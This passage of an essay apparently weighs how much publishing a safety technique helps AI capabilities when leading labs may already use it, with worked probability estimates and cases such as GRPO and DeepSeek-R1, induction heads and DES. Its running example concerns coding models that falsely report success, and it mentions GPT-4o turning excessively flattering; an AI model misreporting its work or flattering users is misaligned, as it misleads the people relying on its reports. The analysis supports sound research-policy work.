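A second insider who independently gave an equally strong hint would raise the probability that leading labs already use the technique to 0.8. The second hint adds nothing if he is only repeating what the first insider told him, and outsiders can't always tell whether he is.

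The hint concerns only one lab. If she also started at 0.5 for the other two labs and keeps those estimates unchanged, *u* rises from 0.5 to 0.56. With the other inputs from the first example, the capabilities cost falls from 6.85 days to 6.5.

If an acquaintance at a lab says he can't discuss a technique but talks freely about everything else, his refusal is a strong hint that the lab uses it. The refusal carries no information if he declines every technical question, which is why careful employees refuse consistently.

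Asking a lab's employee about a technique can reveal it to the lab. To find out whether the lab trains a second model to rerun code and penalise false reports, the researcher has to describe that method to the employee. There is a 50% chance that the lab doesn't have it. If the employee passes it on and the lab adopts it, the lab gains the ten days without any paper. The expected gain is five days for one of the three leaders, or about 1.2 days after averaging over the three and applying their weight of 0.7. That is more than three times the 0.35 days by which the employee's hint changed the researcher's estimate.

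The leak matters most if she later decides not to publish. If she publishes a month afterwards, the lab gets the method only a month early. The safest time to ask is therefore when she has nearly decided to publish, although by then the answer is less likely to change her mind.

She can reduce the risk by asking about the problem rather than the method. Asking "Do you train your coding models against false reports of success?" reveals little, since everyone knows the problem exists. A yes would be weaker evidence than an answer about the method, because the lab could be using a different one.

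A trusted go-between could ask the labs on her behalf and report only a yes or a no. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which leading AI companies share some safety information, might be able to do this. Its members would have to agree to answer, though, and the full text of their information-sharing agreement isn't public.

### From one lab to all of them

Suppose the researcher thinks each of three leading labs has a 0.7 probability of using the method, independently of the others. The probability that at least one uses it is 1 − 0.3³, or about 0.97. The probability that all three use it is 0.7³, or about 0.34.

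"The big labs already do this" is almost certainly true of at least one lab but probably not of all of them. The formula uses only the average across labs, 0.7, because each lab that lacks the method gains from the paper regardless of what the others do.

Labs' use of a technique isn't independent, because they read the same papers and hire each other's staff, and a former member of OpenAI's technical staff has described breakthroughs as spreading informally. Some ideas also circulate widely in the field. Suppose there is an even chance that the checking method is such an idea, in which case each lab uses it with probability 0.9, and otherwise 0.5. Each lab's probability is still 0.7, so the estimated capabilities cost doesn't change. But the probability that all three use it rises from 0.34 under independence to 0.43. If the researcher learns for certain that one lab uses the method, the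 probability for each of the other two rises from 0.7 to about 0.76.

That is a small rise, and some company policies would make it smaller by delaying when departing researchers can bring what they know to another lab. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) reports that DeepMind stops some departing staff from joining rivals for months, and puts some senior researchers on paid leave for a full year.

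### Choosing a starting probability

These calculations began with 0.5 or 0.7, and an author needs a reason to choose one starting number over another. Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, gave a reason to start high in a reply to Leake's post. He wrote that the frontier is hard to see because it is far away and much of it is secret, so people who work outside the leading labs and don't follow the latest literature tend to overestimate how new their ideas are. They may keep doing so if they are too afraid of their ideas to test them.

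This only partly supports a higher *u*, because the labs may already know an idea from using it or from having tried it and dropped it. Chan himself points out that many brilliant ideas in deep learning turned out to be basically useless. If a leading lab tried the university researcher's method and shelved it, *u* for that lab is zero.

His point also applies less to specialists. He notes that the frontier is much closer in a safety subfield, and that researchers there spend most of their time at it. Someone who has worked on false reports in coding models for three years has probably heard of most competing methods, at least the published ones. A newcomer with a clever training trick should start with a much higher guess that labs already use it than the specialist does. Former insiders tend to overestimate what labs already use, so an author who has already raised her own guess shouldn't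 also take the colleague's confidence at face value.

There seems to be no systematic count of how often published techniques were already in use at leading labs. Someone could attempt one by taking a few hundred outside papers from a single year and searching everything the labs have disclosed since for the same techniques. The count would be a minimum, because labs keep much of what they use secret. It would also overrepresent techniques that labs don't mind admitting they use.

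Until someone does this, any starting number is a guess, so a range is more honest. With the inputs from the first example, the researcher's capabilities cost is about 8.1 days if *u* is 0.3 and about 5 days if *u* is 0.8. If she would make the same decision about publishing in both cases, she doesn't need to find out more about the labs.

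## What followers gain from a paper about something leaders already do

Better evidence about *u* changes only the leaders' part of the estimate. The followers' part depends on the university researcher's guess that her paper would put them ten days ahead. To improve that guess, she has to ask what a small company that has never used the method would get from her paper that it couldn't get elsewhere.

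A follower could learn from the paper that the method works, or learn how to carry it out, which makes it easier to replicate. Or its engineers may have known the idea for years, and the paper reminds them of it when they have time to try it. Bostrom's *Information Hazards* has separate names for these cases. An *idea hazard* arises when a general idea creates a risk even without a detailed specification. For example, Bostrom remarks that merely showing a nuclear bomb can be built helps others build one. A *data hazard* arises when the risk lies in the details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. An *attention hazard* can arise even when the idea and the data are already known.

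When a lab sells products made with a secret technique, its competitors learn that something works, and often get a hint about what it is, but they don't learn how to do it. An author who later publishes the technique should count as help to competitors only what the products had not already revealed.

### A search among twenty candidates

Suppose a start-up wants its coding model to stop reporting success when its code has failed. Its engineers have listed 20 methods that might work. Only one does, but all 20 look equally promising, and each takes five days to test. Whatever order the engineers choose, the right method is equally likely to be at any position in it, so they need (20 + 1)/2 = 10.5 tests on average. With *n* candidates, the average is (n + 1)/2.

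Then a leading lab releases a coding model that hardly ever makes false reports. By using it, the engineers rule out 15 of their candidates, and finding the right one among the remaining five would take three tests on average. When the university researcher's paper later names the method, they need only one test.

| What the start-up has seen | Candidates left | Average tests | Days, at five days a test |
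|---|---|---|---|
| Neither the product nor the paper | 20 | 10.5 | 52.5 |
| The leader's product | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| The product and the paper | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The product and the paper together save the start-up 47.5 days, but 37.5 of those come from the product. The paper saves ten days, the figure the researcher used in her first example. If no leader had shipped such a product, the paper would have saved all 47.5 days, and with the other inputs unchanged, her estimate of the capabilities cost would be 15.6 days instead of 4.3. Prior use can therefore reduce what followers gain from a paper, as well as what leaders gain, as long as it has led to something followers can see.

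Some techniques are much easier than others to detect by using a product. Anyone who uses a reasoning model can watch it spend time thinking before it answers. If a lab uses a checker only during training, users can notice only that the model makes fewer false reports, which many other methods might also produce. If the start-up can rule out only five of the 20 candidates by studying the product, it still needs eight tests on average, and the paper saves seven of them, or 35 days.

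The engineers in this example knew that one of their methods would work, which they probably wouldn't have known without the leader's product. Suppose instead that there is an even chance that nothing on the list works, and that success would be worth the cost of 25 tests to the company. Searching the list would take 15.25 tests on average (10.5 if something works, 20 if nothing does), for an expected reward worth 12.5 tests, so the company wouldn't start. Once a rival's product shows that the problem has a solution, the company can expect to run 10.5 tests for a reward worth 25, so it starts. Evidence that a solution exists can therefore prompt a search as well as shorten one. A paper published after the product can't have this effect, but a paper about a technique that leaders use only internally can.

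### Knowing which idea is correct

In the example, a test always gives the right verdict. Real tests often fail because the engineers chose the wrong settings or made a mistake in the code. Suppose a test of the right method succeeds only half the time, and engineers who reach the end of the list without success start again from the top. On average, they go through the whole list once without success and find the method on the next pass. This takes 30.5 tests with 20 candidates, eight with five, and two when the paper has named the method. With five candidates, the paper now saves six tests instead of two.

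Most companies would give up on a method after one failed attempt, and half the time they would never discover that it works. An engineer who has read a convincing paper on the method will suspect the code before doubting the method.

In his reply to Leake's post, Leo Gao, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, said the valuable thing is "the knowledge of which ideas are actually correct", and such a paper gives followers that knowledge. This is reassuring for people with untested ideas, but it counts against well-tested papers. The university researcher compared a dozen versions of her method. That care makes her paper useful to safety researchers, but it also helps followers, because an engineer who can run only one test this month has good reason to choose her method.

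Gao added that it is very hard to convince people if you don't have a reputation for being right. If so, followers would gain more from a paper by a famous group than from the same paper by an unknown student.

### GRPO, o1 and R1

For reasoning models, the proof that they could be built and the method for building them became public at different times. In February 2024 DeepSeek, then little known outside China, published a paper on a mathematics model called DeepSeekMath, which introduced a training method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO).

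In reinforcement learning, the trainer rewards a model's good attempts and needs some baseline to judge whether an attempt was better than expected. The standard approach trains a second model to predict the reward. GRPO does without it. The model answers the same question several times, and the trainer compares each answer with the rest of the group:

A_i = (r_i − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

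Here r_i is the reward for answer *i*, and A_i is how strongly the trainer pushes the model towards or away from that answer. If the model answers a question four times and gets two right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so A_i is +1 for the right answers and −1 for the wrong ones. If it gets all four right, no answer is better than the others and the model learns nothing from that question. Dropping the second model saves a lot of memory, which helps a company that is short of chips.

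DeepSeek disclosed a complete method, but the evidence for it was modest. The method raised a small model's score on a standard set of competition problems from 46.8% to 51.7%. Readers could not tell from this result that reinforcement learning would soon produce models that reason at length.

OpenAI's preview of o1 in September 2024 showed outsiders that reinforcement learning could teach a model to reason in a chain of thought. The company said that results kept improving with more of this training and with more time to think. It did not publish the algorithm, the rewards or the data, and it showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning. Outsiders could rule out some methods but still disagreed about which one OpenAI had used. Some thought that it rewarded each step of the reasoning separately, and others that the model searched through a tree of possible continuations.

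DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model in November, about ten weeks after o1. It is hard to say how much o1 helped, since DeepSeek already had GRPO and an OpenAI research executive said DeepSeek had found some of the core ideas independently.

The R1 paper followed in January 2025 and named the method. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the main innovation was to reward the model for reaching correct answers instead of training it on reasoning examples selected by people, and GRPO made this more efficient. The DeepSeek team also reported that rewarding individual steps and using tree search had not worked for them. They warned that this didn't prove either approach useless, but a follower choosing what to test first would have found the failures almost as helpful as the success. DeepSeek released the model's weights but not its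 training data or code.

Replications began within days. Jiayi Pan, a doctoral student at Berkeley, reported that his group had reproduced the behaviour of R1-Zero for less than $30 of computing, though in a small model playing an arithmetic game, which is a long way from a competitive product. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, started a public project to rebuild the parts that DeepSeek had not released. The peer-reviewed version of the paper, published in September, reported that training R1 cost $294,000 on top of about $6 million for the base model, so a follower that already had a good base model could afford the rest. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that almost all reinforcement learning work on language models that year "might have been inspired by R1 one way or another".

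GRPO had been public for eleven months when DeepSeek released R1. Blankvoort (2026), in *The benefits of open-source AI*, tracked how often the term appears in AI preprints and found that its use grew very quickly after the release. Word counts reflect what researchers write about, which is only a rough guide to what developers use. Still, the order of events suggests that a published method can go largely unused until someone releases a model that makes people want it. Followers may therefore ignore the university researcher's paper when it comes out and return to it a year later, when a leading lab ships a coding model that customers love. Her estimate should include that later gain, although she can't know when it will come.

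The source of R1's abilities is disputed, which affects how much credit the recipe deserves. *Distillation* means training a model on the output of a stronger one. Days after R1's release, OpenAI said it was reviewing indications that DeepSeek had distilled its models, according to Axios' *OpenAI says DeepSeek may have "inappropriately" used its models' output*. OpenAI's terms of use forbid distilling its models to build competing products. David Sacks, then the White House's lead on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had done so. DeepSeek later told the referees of its paper that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the base model, like most others, had learned from a web that already contained AI-written text.

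Other labs' replications are evidence that the R1 paper's recipe works without data copied from OpenAI's models. If DeepSeek had copied such data, as it was accused of doing, and the recipe had depended on it, the paper would have given followers less than it seemed to. Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face engineer who refereed the paper, couldn't be certain that DeepSeek had used no OpenAI examples, but he thought other labs' attempts showed that the recipe was good enough without them.

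Followers can also use distillation, which doesn't require a paper. A start-up that can buy access to a leading coding model could train its own model on thousands of that model's honest failure reports, even if its supplier's terms forbid it. If this would have worked, the start-up gains less from publication of the checking method than the search example implies.

### What it costs to reproduce a paper

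A company that knows which method to use still has to make it work, and the effort this takes depends heavily on what the paper's authors release besides the text. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce 30 highly cited AI papers, ten each from 2012, 2014 and 2016. They set aside eight that needed data or hardware they couldn't get, and spent at most 40 hours on each of the others.

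Seven of the remaining 22 papers shared both code and data, and the team reproduced six of them (86%) at least in part. The other 15 shared only data, and the team reproduced five (33%). Code quality mattered surprisingly little, since the team could work with poorly documented or incomplete code, but it could not reproduce either of the two papers that shared only compiled programs instead of readable source code. Twelve of the 22 papers described their implementation ambiguously, which helps explain why even messy code was so useful.

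The samples are so small that the usual 95% intervals overlap, running from about 49% to 97% with code and from about 15% to 58% without it. A paper also counted as partly reproduced if only one of its experiments matched. The papers were not chosen at random, and authors who share code may be the ones whose results were already solid.

With those cautions, we can use the rates to estimate roughly how much time releasing code saves. If engineers learned nothing from a failed attempt and tried again, they would need three attempts on average at a success rate of 33%, and about 1.2 at 86%. At 40 hours an attempt, that is 120 hours against 47, a difference of about nine working days. In the search example, naming the method saved the start-up ten days, so the code could matter as much to a follower as the idea. Engineers do learn from failures, which shrinks the difference, but some papers will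 never reproduce, which widens it.

Authors can reveal more by answering questions. Edward Raff reproduced 63.5% of 255 machine-learning papers without using their authors' code, and the rate rose to 84% after he contacted the authors.

Sharing code has become normal. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used language models to classify 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences. Among the empirical papers, the share that came with both code and data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. They also estimate that the share that could be reproduced rose from 28% to 64%, but they applied the 33% and 86% rates to every year, so this estimate rests on the same 22 papers. An author who follows current custom will probably release the code, and so should estimate how much followers gain when they have it.

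#### AI agents

The people in these studies worked by hand, but much of this work is now passing to AI agents. OpenAI's *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, April 2025) is a test in which agents had to rebuild 20 papers from the 2024 ICML conference from scratch. They received the text and some clarifications from the authors, but were not allowed to use the authors' code. Graders split the work into 8,316 small pass-or-fail requirements. The best agent scored 21.0%. On three of the papers, machine-learning PhDs scored 41.4% after 48 hours, counting the best of three attempts, and OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6%. o1 scored higher, at 43.4%, on a version that required it only to write the code, not run it.

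Scores have risen steeply since then. The Decoder reported in 2026 that Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max scores 93 on PaperBench, the highest in the company's own comparison. Vendors choose how they run these tests, though, and newer models may have trained on the ICML papers' code, since the papers have been public for two years. On CORE-Bench, agents rerun code that authors have released. The top score on its hardest tasks was 21% in 2024. A model released in late 2025 reached 78%, and the people who run the test now consider it solved, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026).

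Newer papers are harder to reproduce. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could reproduce one central result from each of 100 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference. When code, data and trained weights were available, the best agent succeeded on 41% of the papers. The best rate was 27% without the weights, when the agent had to train the model itself, and 15% without the code. Failed attempts used on average only 29% of their computing budget, so computing power was not the obstacle. In the most common kind of failure, the agent wrote the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers.

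The 41% also reflects the released weights, so the increase from 15% to 27% better shows how much code alone helps. That is a ratio of 1.8, smaller than the 2.6 that Gundersen and colleagues found for people. The absolute rates will soon be out of date. The test covered four models and none of the strongest closed ones. GPT-6 Astra, a stronger model, had the highest average score, 59%, in a test of 93 reproductions in fields outside machine learning, such as photonics and chemistry. It fully reproduced only 13 of them, according to *PAPERBENCHX* (2026). Those tasks need specialist simulation software, so an agent that struggles with them may still do well at reproducing a training method.

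Companies are also training agents specifically for this work. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) trained an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters to recreate figures from published papers, with an hour and a small share of one graphics chip for each figure. The trained model directs a larger coding agent from OpenAI. An automated judge preferred its work to that of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the machine-learning tasks and 60% of tasks from other sciences. The training method was a variant of GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in a 2024 paper, so that paper helped a small company build a tool that makes other papers easier to reproduce.

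In the search example, faster replication lowers the capabilities cost of publishing. Suppose agents cut a test from five days to one. After the leader's product, the start-up would find the method by itself in three days, and with the paper it would need one day, so the paper saves two days instead of ten. Agents that speed up every test therefore reduce the time a paper saves a follower that was already searching. But they increase the gain for companies that couldn't have afforded to search at all. They also increase the gain if they are much better at following a description than at finding the right method among many, and the gap between the 41% and the 15% suggests that they depend heavily on what they are given.

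### When a paper only draws attention

A paper can help capabilities researchers even if it gives them no method to copy and no proof that their own project will work. The best-known case in AI safety is Anthropic's 2022 work on induction heads, part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the parts of a trained model do. An induction head is a part of a language model that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word in the text and predicts whatever followed it. If a document mentions "Mrs Okonkwo" once, the head makes "Okonkwo" more likely the next time the model reads "Mrs". The researchers argued that heads like this account for much of a model's ability to learn from its prompt.

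At about the same time, Dan Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues at Stanford were working on state-space models as an alternative to the transformer. These models keep a running summary of the text instead of comparing each word with all the others, so they need less computation on long documents. The team built small tests modelled on induction heads, found that existing state-space models failed them, and designed an architecture called H3 to pass them. Michael Poli and colleagues used similar tests when they designed Hyena, another alternative, published in February 2023. Two safety researchers reported that year that both teams had confirmed the induction heads work was a core motivation.

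Anthropic's paper contained neither architecture, but it identified which of a language model's many abilities the designers should focus on and gave them a quick way to test for it. In the search example, this is like shortening each test and moving a few candidates to the top of the list.

No one knows how much sooner H3 arrived as a result. The Stanford group was already working on state-space models and would probably have found some other diagnostic test. Most leading models still use transformers, although some commercial models combine them with later designs from the same line of research. The two safety researchers could name no other cases in which interpretability had clearly led to capability gains. They explained that the field was still too far behind to be useful to anyone, and warned that this could change.

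The opposite view, called the "nobody cares" model, holds that hardly anyone will read or use a given piece of alignment research, so publishing it usually does little harm. On this view, real caution is needed only when a careless developer is likely to pay attention and the work would give that developer a large gain almost immediately. The researcher who proposed the model compared a nearly finished idea to a software library that is 95% complete, which nobody uses. People who need the function start from scratch. He guessed that publishing 95% of the insights behind a project would shorten the time until someone else completed it by perhaps 10%, and that publishing all of them without an impressive demonstration would shorten it by perhaps 20%.

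If a follower would have needed two years to reach the checking method, 20% of that time is nearly five months, far more than the ten days in the first example. The 20% figure is a guess one person made while thinking about his own theoretical work, and he offered no data for it.

A commenter objected that the researcher's model leaves out pioneers. The commenter argued that most people follow whatever is popular, but someone trying to build the first rocket while everyone else is improving trains will search the obscure literature on heat-resistant tiles and recognise what they need without a demonstration. The researcher largely accepted this. His model describes the average reader better than the few who already know what they are looking for.

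Its main weakness here is the condition about demonstrations. When a leading lab already uses a technique in a product that people can try, the lab has supplied the demonstration. A safety paper with no impressive results may still contain the instructions for something people have already seen working. GRPO went from near obscurity to wide use in roughly this way, except that DeepSeek supplied both the instructions and the demonstration.

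### Sixteen years of secret prior use

In one example from cryptography, the length of the prior use is known. In the 1970s IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that the US government adopted for its unclassified data. The National Security Agency (NSA), the government's codemaking and codebreaking agency, took part in the discussions. The design included eight published tables of numbers whose purpose IBM did not explain, and some outsiders suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in them.

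In 1990 two Israeli cryptographers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published an attack called differential cryptanalysis. An attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, studies how the differences carry through to the output, and works back to the key. The attack broke several other ciphers, but DES resisted it remarkably well. Don Coppersmith, who had worked on the design at IBM, explained why in a 1994 article in the *IBM Journal of Research and Development*. His team had known about the attack in 1974 and had chosen the cipher's tables to withstand it. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept its reasons secret, because explaining them would have revealed a technique that worked against many ciphers and reduced the United States' lead in cryptography.

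When Biham and Shamir published differential cryptanalysis in 1990, they didn't know that the leaders, IBM and the NSA, already had it. The leaders gained almost nothing from the paper, but everyone else gained an attack that the leaders had kept secret for 16 years. The tables in the DES cipher were public from the start and in a sense contained the answer, but outsiders couldn't work backwards from them to the attack. A company studying a leading lab's coding model may be similarly unable to work out the techniques behind it.

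The comparison with cryptography is imperfect because few people outside governments studied ciphers in 1974, but thousands now work on training language models. They change employers often, so a training method is unlikely to stay secret for 16 years. Publishing the attack also helped defenders, who could test new ciphers against it and built the replacement for DES to resist it. A follower can also gain a safer model from a safety paper, a benefit that *C* leaves out.

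### Writing that the labs already do it

An author may try to reassure readers by writing that leading labs already use a technique. Followers can learn from this that the technique works. The statement helps them most when the leaders' products don't reveal the technique, because it may then be the only public sign that the technique works at scale.

How much it helps depends on whether they believe it. Earlier, news that the leaders used a technique raised the probability that it worked from 30% to 77%, on the assumption that leaders adopt 80% of the techniques that work and 10% of those that don't. But that was reliable news, and the author's sentence may be hearsay. Suppose authors write it half the time when it is true and one time in five when it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the reader's probability then rises only to

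0.3 × 0.44 / (0.3 × 0.44 + 0.7 × 0.23) = 0.45

Here 0.44 is the chance of seeing the sentence if the technique works, and 0.23 is the chance of seeing it if the technique doesn't. A company that tests only methods with at least a 40% chance of working would now test this one. If the author adds that a former employee of a named lab confirmed the claim, the probability that the technique works moves closer to 77%.

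When the lab has already disclosed its use of the technique, as Anthropic did with inoculation prompting, the sentence gives followers at most a reminder, because they could have read the disclosure themselves.

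## What a lab that already uses the technique can still gain

The university researcher also guessed that the leader residual, rL, was one day. At a 90% probability of prior use, each day of rL adds 0.63 days to the capabilities cost, so a residual of five days would raise the cost from 4.33 days to 6.85. That increase is four times the reduction she would get if she were certain that every leader uses the method.

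The gains that remain for a lab that already has the technique are hard to observe. An outsider needs evidence that the lab had the technique before the outside work appeared, and that the lab then did something it hadn't planned. Labs seldom publish their plans, so the public cases from 2025 and 2026 are mostly suggestive.

### Disputes inside a lab

A lab's staff can disagree about a technique the lab already uses. Suppose half of a coding team wants to run the checker on every training example, and the other half thinks this wastes chips. An internal experiment would take two weeks and computing power that nobody wants to give up. The researcher's comparison of a dozen versions might settle the disagreement in an afternoon, and the lab would then make a better choice about two weeks sooner.

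We would know that an outside result had helped a lab in this way if staff credited it for a decision they had been unable to make. No lab paper, system card or interview from 2025 or 2026 seems to give such credit for a training method. The nearest cases come from OpenAI's reaction to DeepSeek's R1, but they concern what the company shows and releases.

OpenAI hid o1's reasoning. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, Altman said the company had good reasons for doing so, but that this had left room for someone else to have a "viral moment". OpenAI soon changed its next reasoning model, o3-mini, to show more of its thinking, though it still kept the raw reasoning hidden. In TechRadar's *OpenAI changes ChatGPT o3-mini to work more like DeepSeek-R1*, the company said users wanted to understand how the model reached its answers.

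The other case is about openness. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) quotes Altman from a Reddit question session less than two weeks after R1 came out. In a reply about releasing model weights, which Simon Willison (2025) reproduced, Altman added that "not everyone at OpenAI shares this view" and that it wasn't the company's highest priority. OpenAI released open-weight models that August. R1 may have strengthened the case for openness in an existing argument at OpenAI, but it was a popular free product as well as a paper, and safety papers rarely come with such a product.

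### Shelved ideas

A lab that dropped a technique may still have the code and some of the people who wrote it, so it can restart quickly once someone solves the problem that made it stop. Suppose a lab tried the checking method on a large coding model, found that the checker doubled the cost of training, and stopped. If the university researcher shows that a checker a tenth of the size catches nearly as many false reports, the lab could have the method running within weeks.

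Decisions to shelve an idea also go out of date. A method that failed on 2023 models may work on much stronger ones, but staff have little reason to repeat a failed experiment until someone reports a success.

The best evidence that labs revive failed techniques would be a lab paper that describes the lab's earlier failure and cites the outside work that fixed it. There seems to be no such paper from 2025 or 2026, but labs disclose little about their failures, so this absence is only weak evidence that revivals don't happen. An older example, from the history of RLHF, is a language prototype that OpenAI shelved in 2017.

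The closest recent candidate for such a gain is Codex. OpenAI released a coding model of that name in 2021, and GitHub built its Copilot assistant on it. In 2025, after Anthropic had taken a strong lead in coding, OpenAI put new effort into a coding agent under the old name. Latent Space's *How GPT5 + Codex took over Agentic Coding*, an interview with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, opens with the hosts' impression that Anthropic's success "seems to have ignited a fire in OpenAI". Anthropic's sales, not a paper, prompted the effort. The gain also didn't show up on SWE-bench, the usual test, which is a set of real software bugs. The new model solved 74.5% of the problems, and GPT-5 had solved 74.9% of a slightly smaller set.

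A contest gives cleaner evidence that a neglected idea can help even strong developers. *Parameter Golf* (2026) analyzes entries to a model-building competition, including a separate analysis of the 429 entries that were already competitive. In that group, n-gram blending had an estimated effect of 0.080, with a 95% interval (0.06 to 0.10) entirely above that of every other technique. The method mixes a model's predictions with simple counts of which short sequences usually come next. N-gram counts are much older than neural language models, so most entrants had presumably heard of them. A competitor who knew the idea but had set it aside stood to gain a lot from seeing it work.

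### From one team to another

If only a lab's coding team uses the checking method, the assistant team may not be able to open that team's notes, but it can read the researcher's conference paper. Someone who reads the paper might also ask around and discover that the lab already has a working version.

Outsiders could infer that a paper had spread a technique within a lab if one of the lab's models had long behaved as though its developers used the technique and a second model began to behave that way soon after the paper came out. They would still have to rule out ordinary internal sharing. No lab document or interview from 2025 or 2026 seems to report such a case.

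In a small example from *Stateless Language Agents* (2026), four AI agents worked on a compiler for the programming language Lua and shared their experiment notes. On attempt 89, one of them added some missing number formats, which raised the best score from 82.97 to 83.52, and recorded the change. On attempt 116, a candidate from a different line of work took the lead with 86.81. It had never included the number formats, and the leading version went without them for 33 attempts, about an eighth of the run, until another agent searched the old notes for improvements that the leader lacked.

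Every agent had access to the notes throughout. Human teams working on separate projects, sometimes under rules against sharing, may well take longer to notice such a gap.

### Explanations that make a method easier to tune

A company can run a training method for a year without knowing why it sometimes fails. If an outside paper explains the failure, the company's engineers can fix it without testing dozens of settings.

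DeepSeek is the closest candidate, although it usually follows other labs. It invented GRPO and publishes enough for outsiders to see what it later changed. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), its report on a model from that December, describes two fixes.

The first concerns the penalty that stops a model from drifting too far during training. DeepSeek estimated the drift from answers written by an older version of the model, although the penalty applied to the current version. This made the estimate systematically wrong. The fix multiplies each sampled term by

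(probability under the current version) / (probability under the older version)

If the older version would choose a word 10% of the time and the current one 20%, the ratio is 2, so the word counts double.

The second repair is to drop from training the wrong answers that the current model has moved too far away from. DeepSeek's engineers found that this stabilised some otherwise unstable runs.

Two months earlier, *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025), by another team, had described the cause of a related fault in mixture-of-experts models. In these models, a router decides which parts of the model handle each piece of text, and it can choose differently when the model writes an answer than when the trainer processes that answer. The team made the choices match and tested the fix on an older DeepSeek model, where plain GRPO training collapsed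 at step 100. With the fix, training was still stable when the run ended at step 250, and scores were about two to six points higher.

Both groups faced a mismatch between the model that writes the answers and the model that learns from them. Given the dates, DeepSeek could have learned from the other team, but it could also have found the problem by itself, because a company that trains with GRPO every day will run into instability. A lab paper that credited an outside diagnosis for a changed setting would be much better evidence.

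Christopher Potts, a Stanford professor who studies how models work internally, gives an older example of an explanation that improved a technique everybody already used. Transformers need positional encodings, signals that mark each word's position in the text. According to his *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), researchers studied the early encodings closely, identified their limits, and found schemes that helped make today's very long inputs possible. Potts counts this as interpretability in a broad sense, and a narrower definition would give interpretability less of the credit.

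### "We will pull up some releases"

A paper may also lead a lab to hurry by helping its rivals adopt the technique and catch up. The clearest public example is OpenAI, which already had its own reasoning models when DeepSeek released R1. A week after the release, Altman posted on X that R1 was impressive for its price and that it was "legit invigorating to have a new competitor", according to BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype* (2025). He added that "we will pull up some releases."

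This is good evidence that a leading lab can react to someone else's use of a method it already has, but much weaker evidence that any release date moved. OpenAI had announced o3-mini in December and planned to launch it by the end of January. On 17 January, three days before R1 came out, Altman said that a final version was ready and would launch in a couple of weeks, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, *OpenAI Finalizes 'o3 mini' Reasoning AI Model Version, To Launch It Soon*. It launched on 31 January, which OpenAI maintained was its original schedule, according to the newsletter article *Reasoning in High Gear*. Days later OpenAI released deep research, an agent based on the larger o3 model. Deep research could be one of the releases Altman meant, but its originally planned date isn't public, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell.

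Altman also had reasons to sound energetic. DeepSeek's popularity had just shaken stock markets, and shares in OpenAI's partner SoftBank were still falling the next morning, The Standard reported. It is easy to promise faster releases in such a week. In the same thread, he wrote that OpenAI was "mostly" excited to continue with its research roadmap, which suggests that R1 had not changed the research.

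His later comments fit this reading. He told Stratechery that the model's capability was "not the thing" that made DeepSeek go viral, and credited the visible reasoning and free access. He called the episode "a good wake-up call" and said it had changed his mind about what to offer free users. A newsletter, The AI Corner, reports that he described DeepSeek's model as not a big research update internally. Executives have reason to play down a rival's research, but the changes that outsiders could see were also to products.

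Releasing a finished model earlier also adds little to rL by itself, because the capabilities cost counts days of research progress. If OpenAI had released a finished model two weeks early, its researchers would have had the same model as before. An earlier release can do other harm, by shortening safety tests or letting trailing labs study the product sooner.

An ordinary safety paper has a small chance of setting off such a reaction. Suppose a rival has a 1% chance of building a hit product on the checking method, and a leader would respond by speeding up its own research by five days. The expected gain is then 0.05 days.

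### Why the residual is usually small

A careful paper helps a follower most by showing that a method works, as Gao's remark about correct ideas suggests. A lab with the method in production already knows this. It has also tested the method on its own models and data, often at a scale no university can afford, and it has little reason to replace a working version with one that an outsider tried on a small model.

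Academic evidence is often about older models too. *Frontier Lag* (2026) audits how far published evaluations trail the strongest systems. It notes that papers in the first issues of one medical AI journal were written when GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were the models to test, before reasoning models existed. It also warns that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth", so a finding about an old model may still hold, but a lab with newer models can check it before the paper comes out.

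*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which models how smaller developers catch up, notes that a frontier company may have innovations specific to its own combination of models, hardware and software. If a lab has adapted the checking method to its own systems, the best settings in the safety paper may be wrong for those systems.

Potts also offers evidence against his own field, interpretability. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering in 2025, people noticed the problem from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by adjusting later-stage training and the system prompt. As far as is publicly known, research into the model's internal workings played no part. His example deserves some weight because he wants the field to succeed.

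### Why it can be large

When a lab already uses a technique, its average gain from a paper on it can also be small even though a few papers help a lot. Suppose that out of a hundred such papers, ninety teach the lab nothing, nine save it a day each and one saves it fifty days. The average saving is 0.59 days per paper, but an engineer at the lab could truthfully say that papers like this almost never help.

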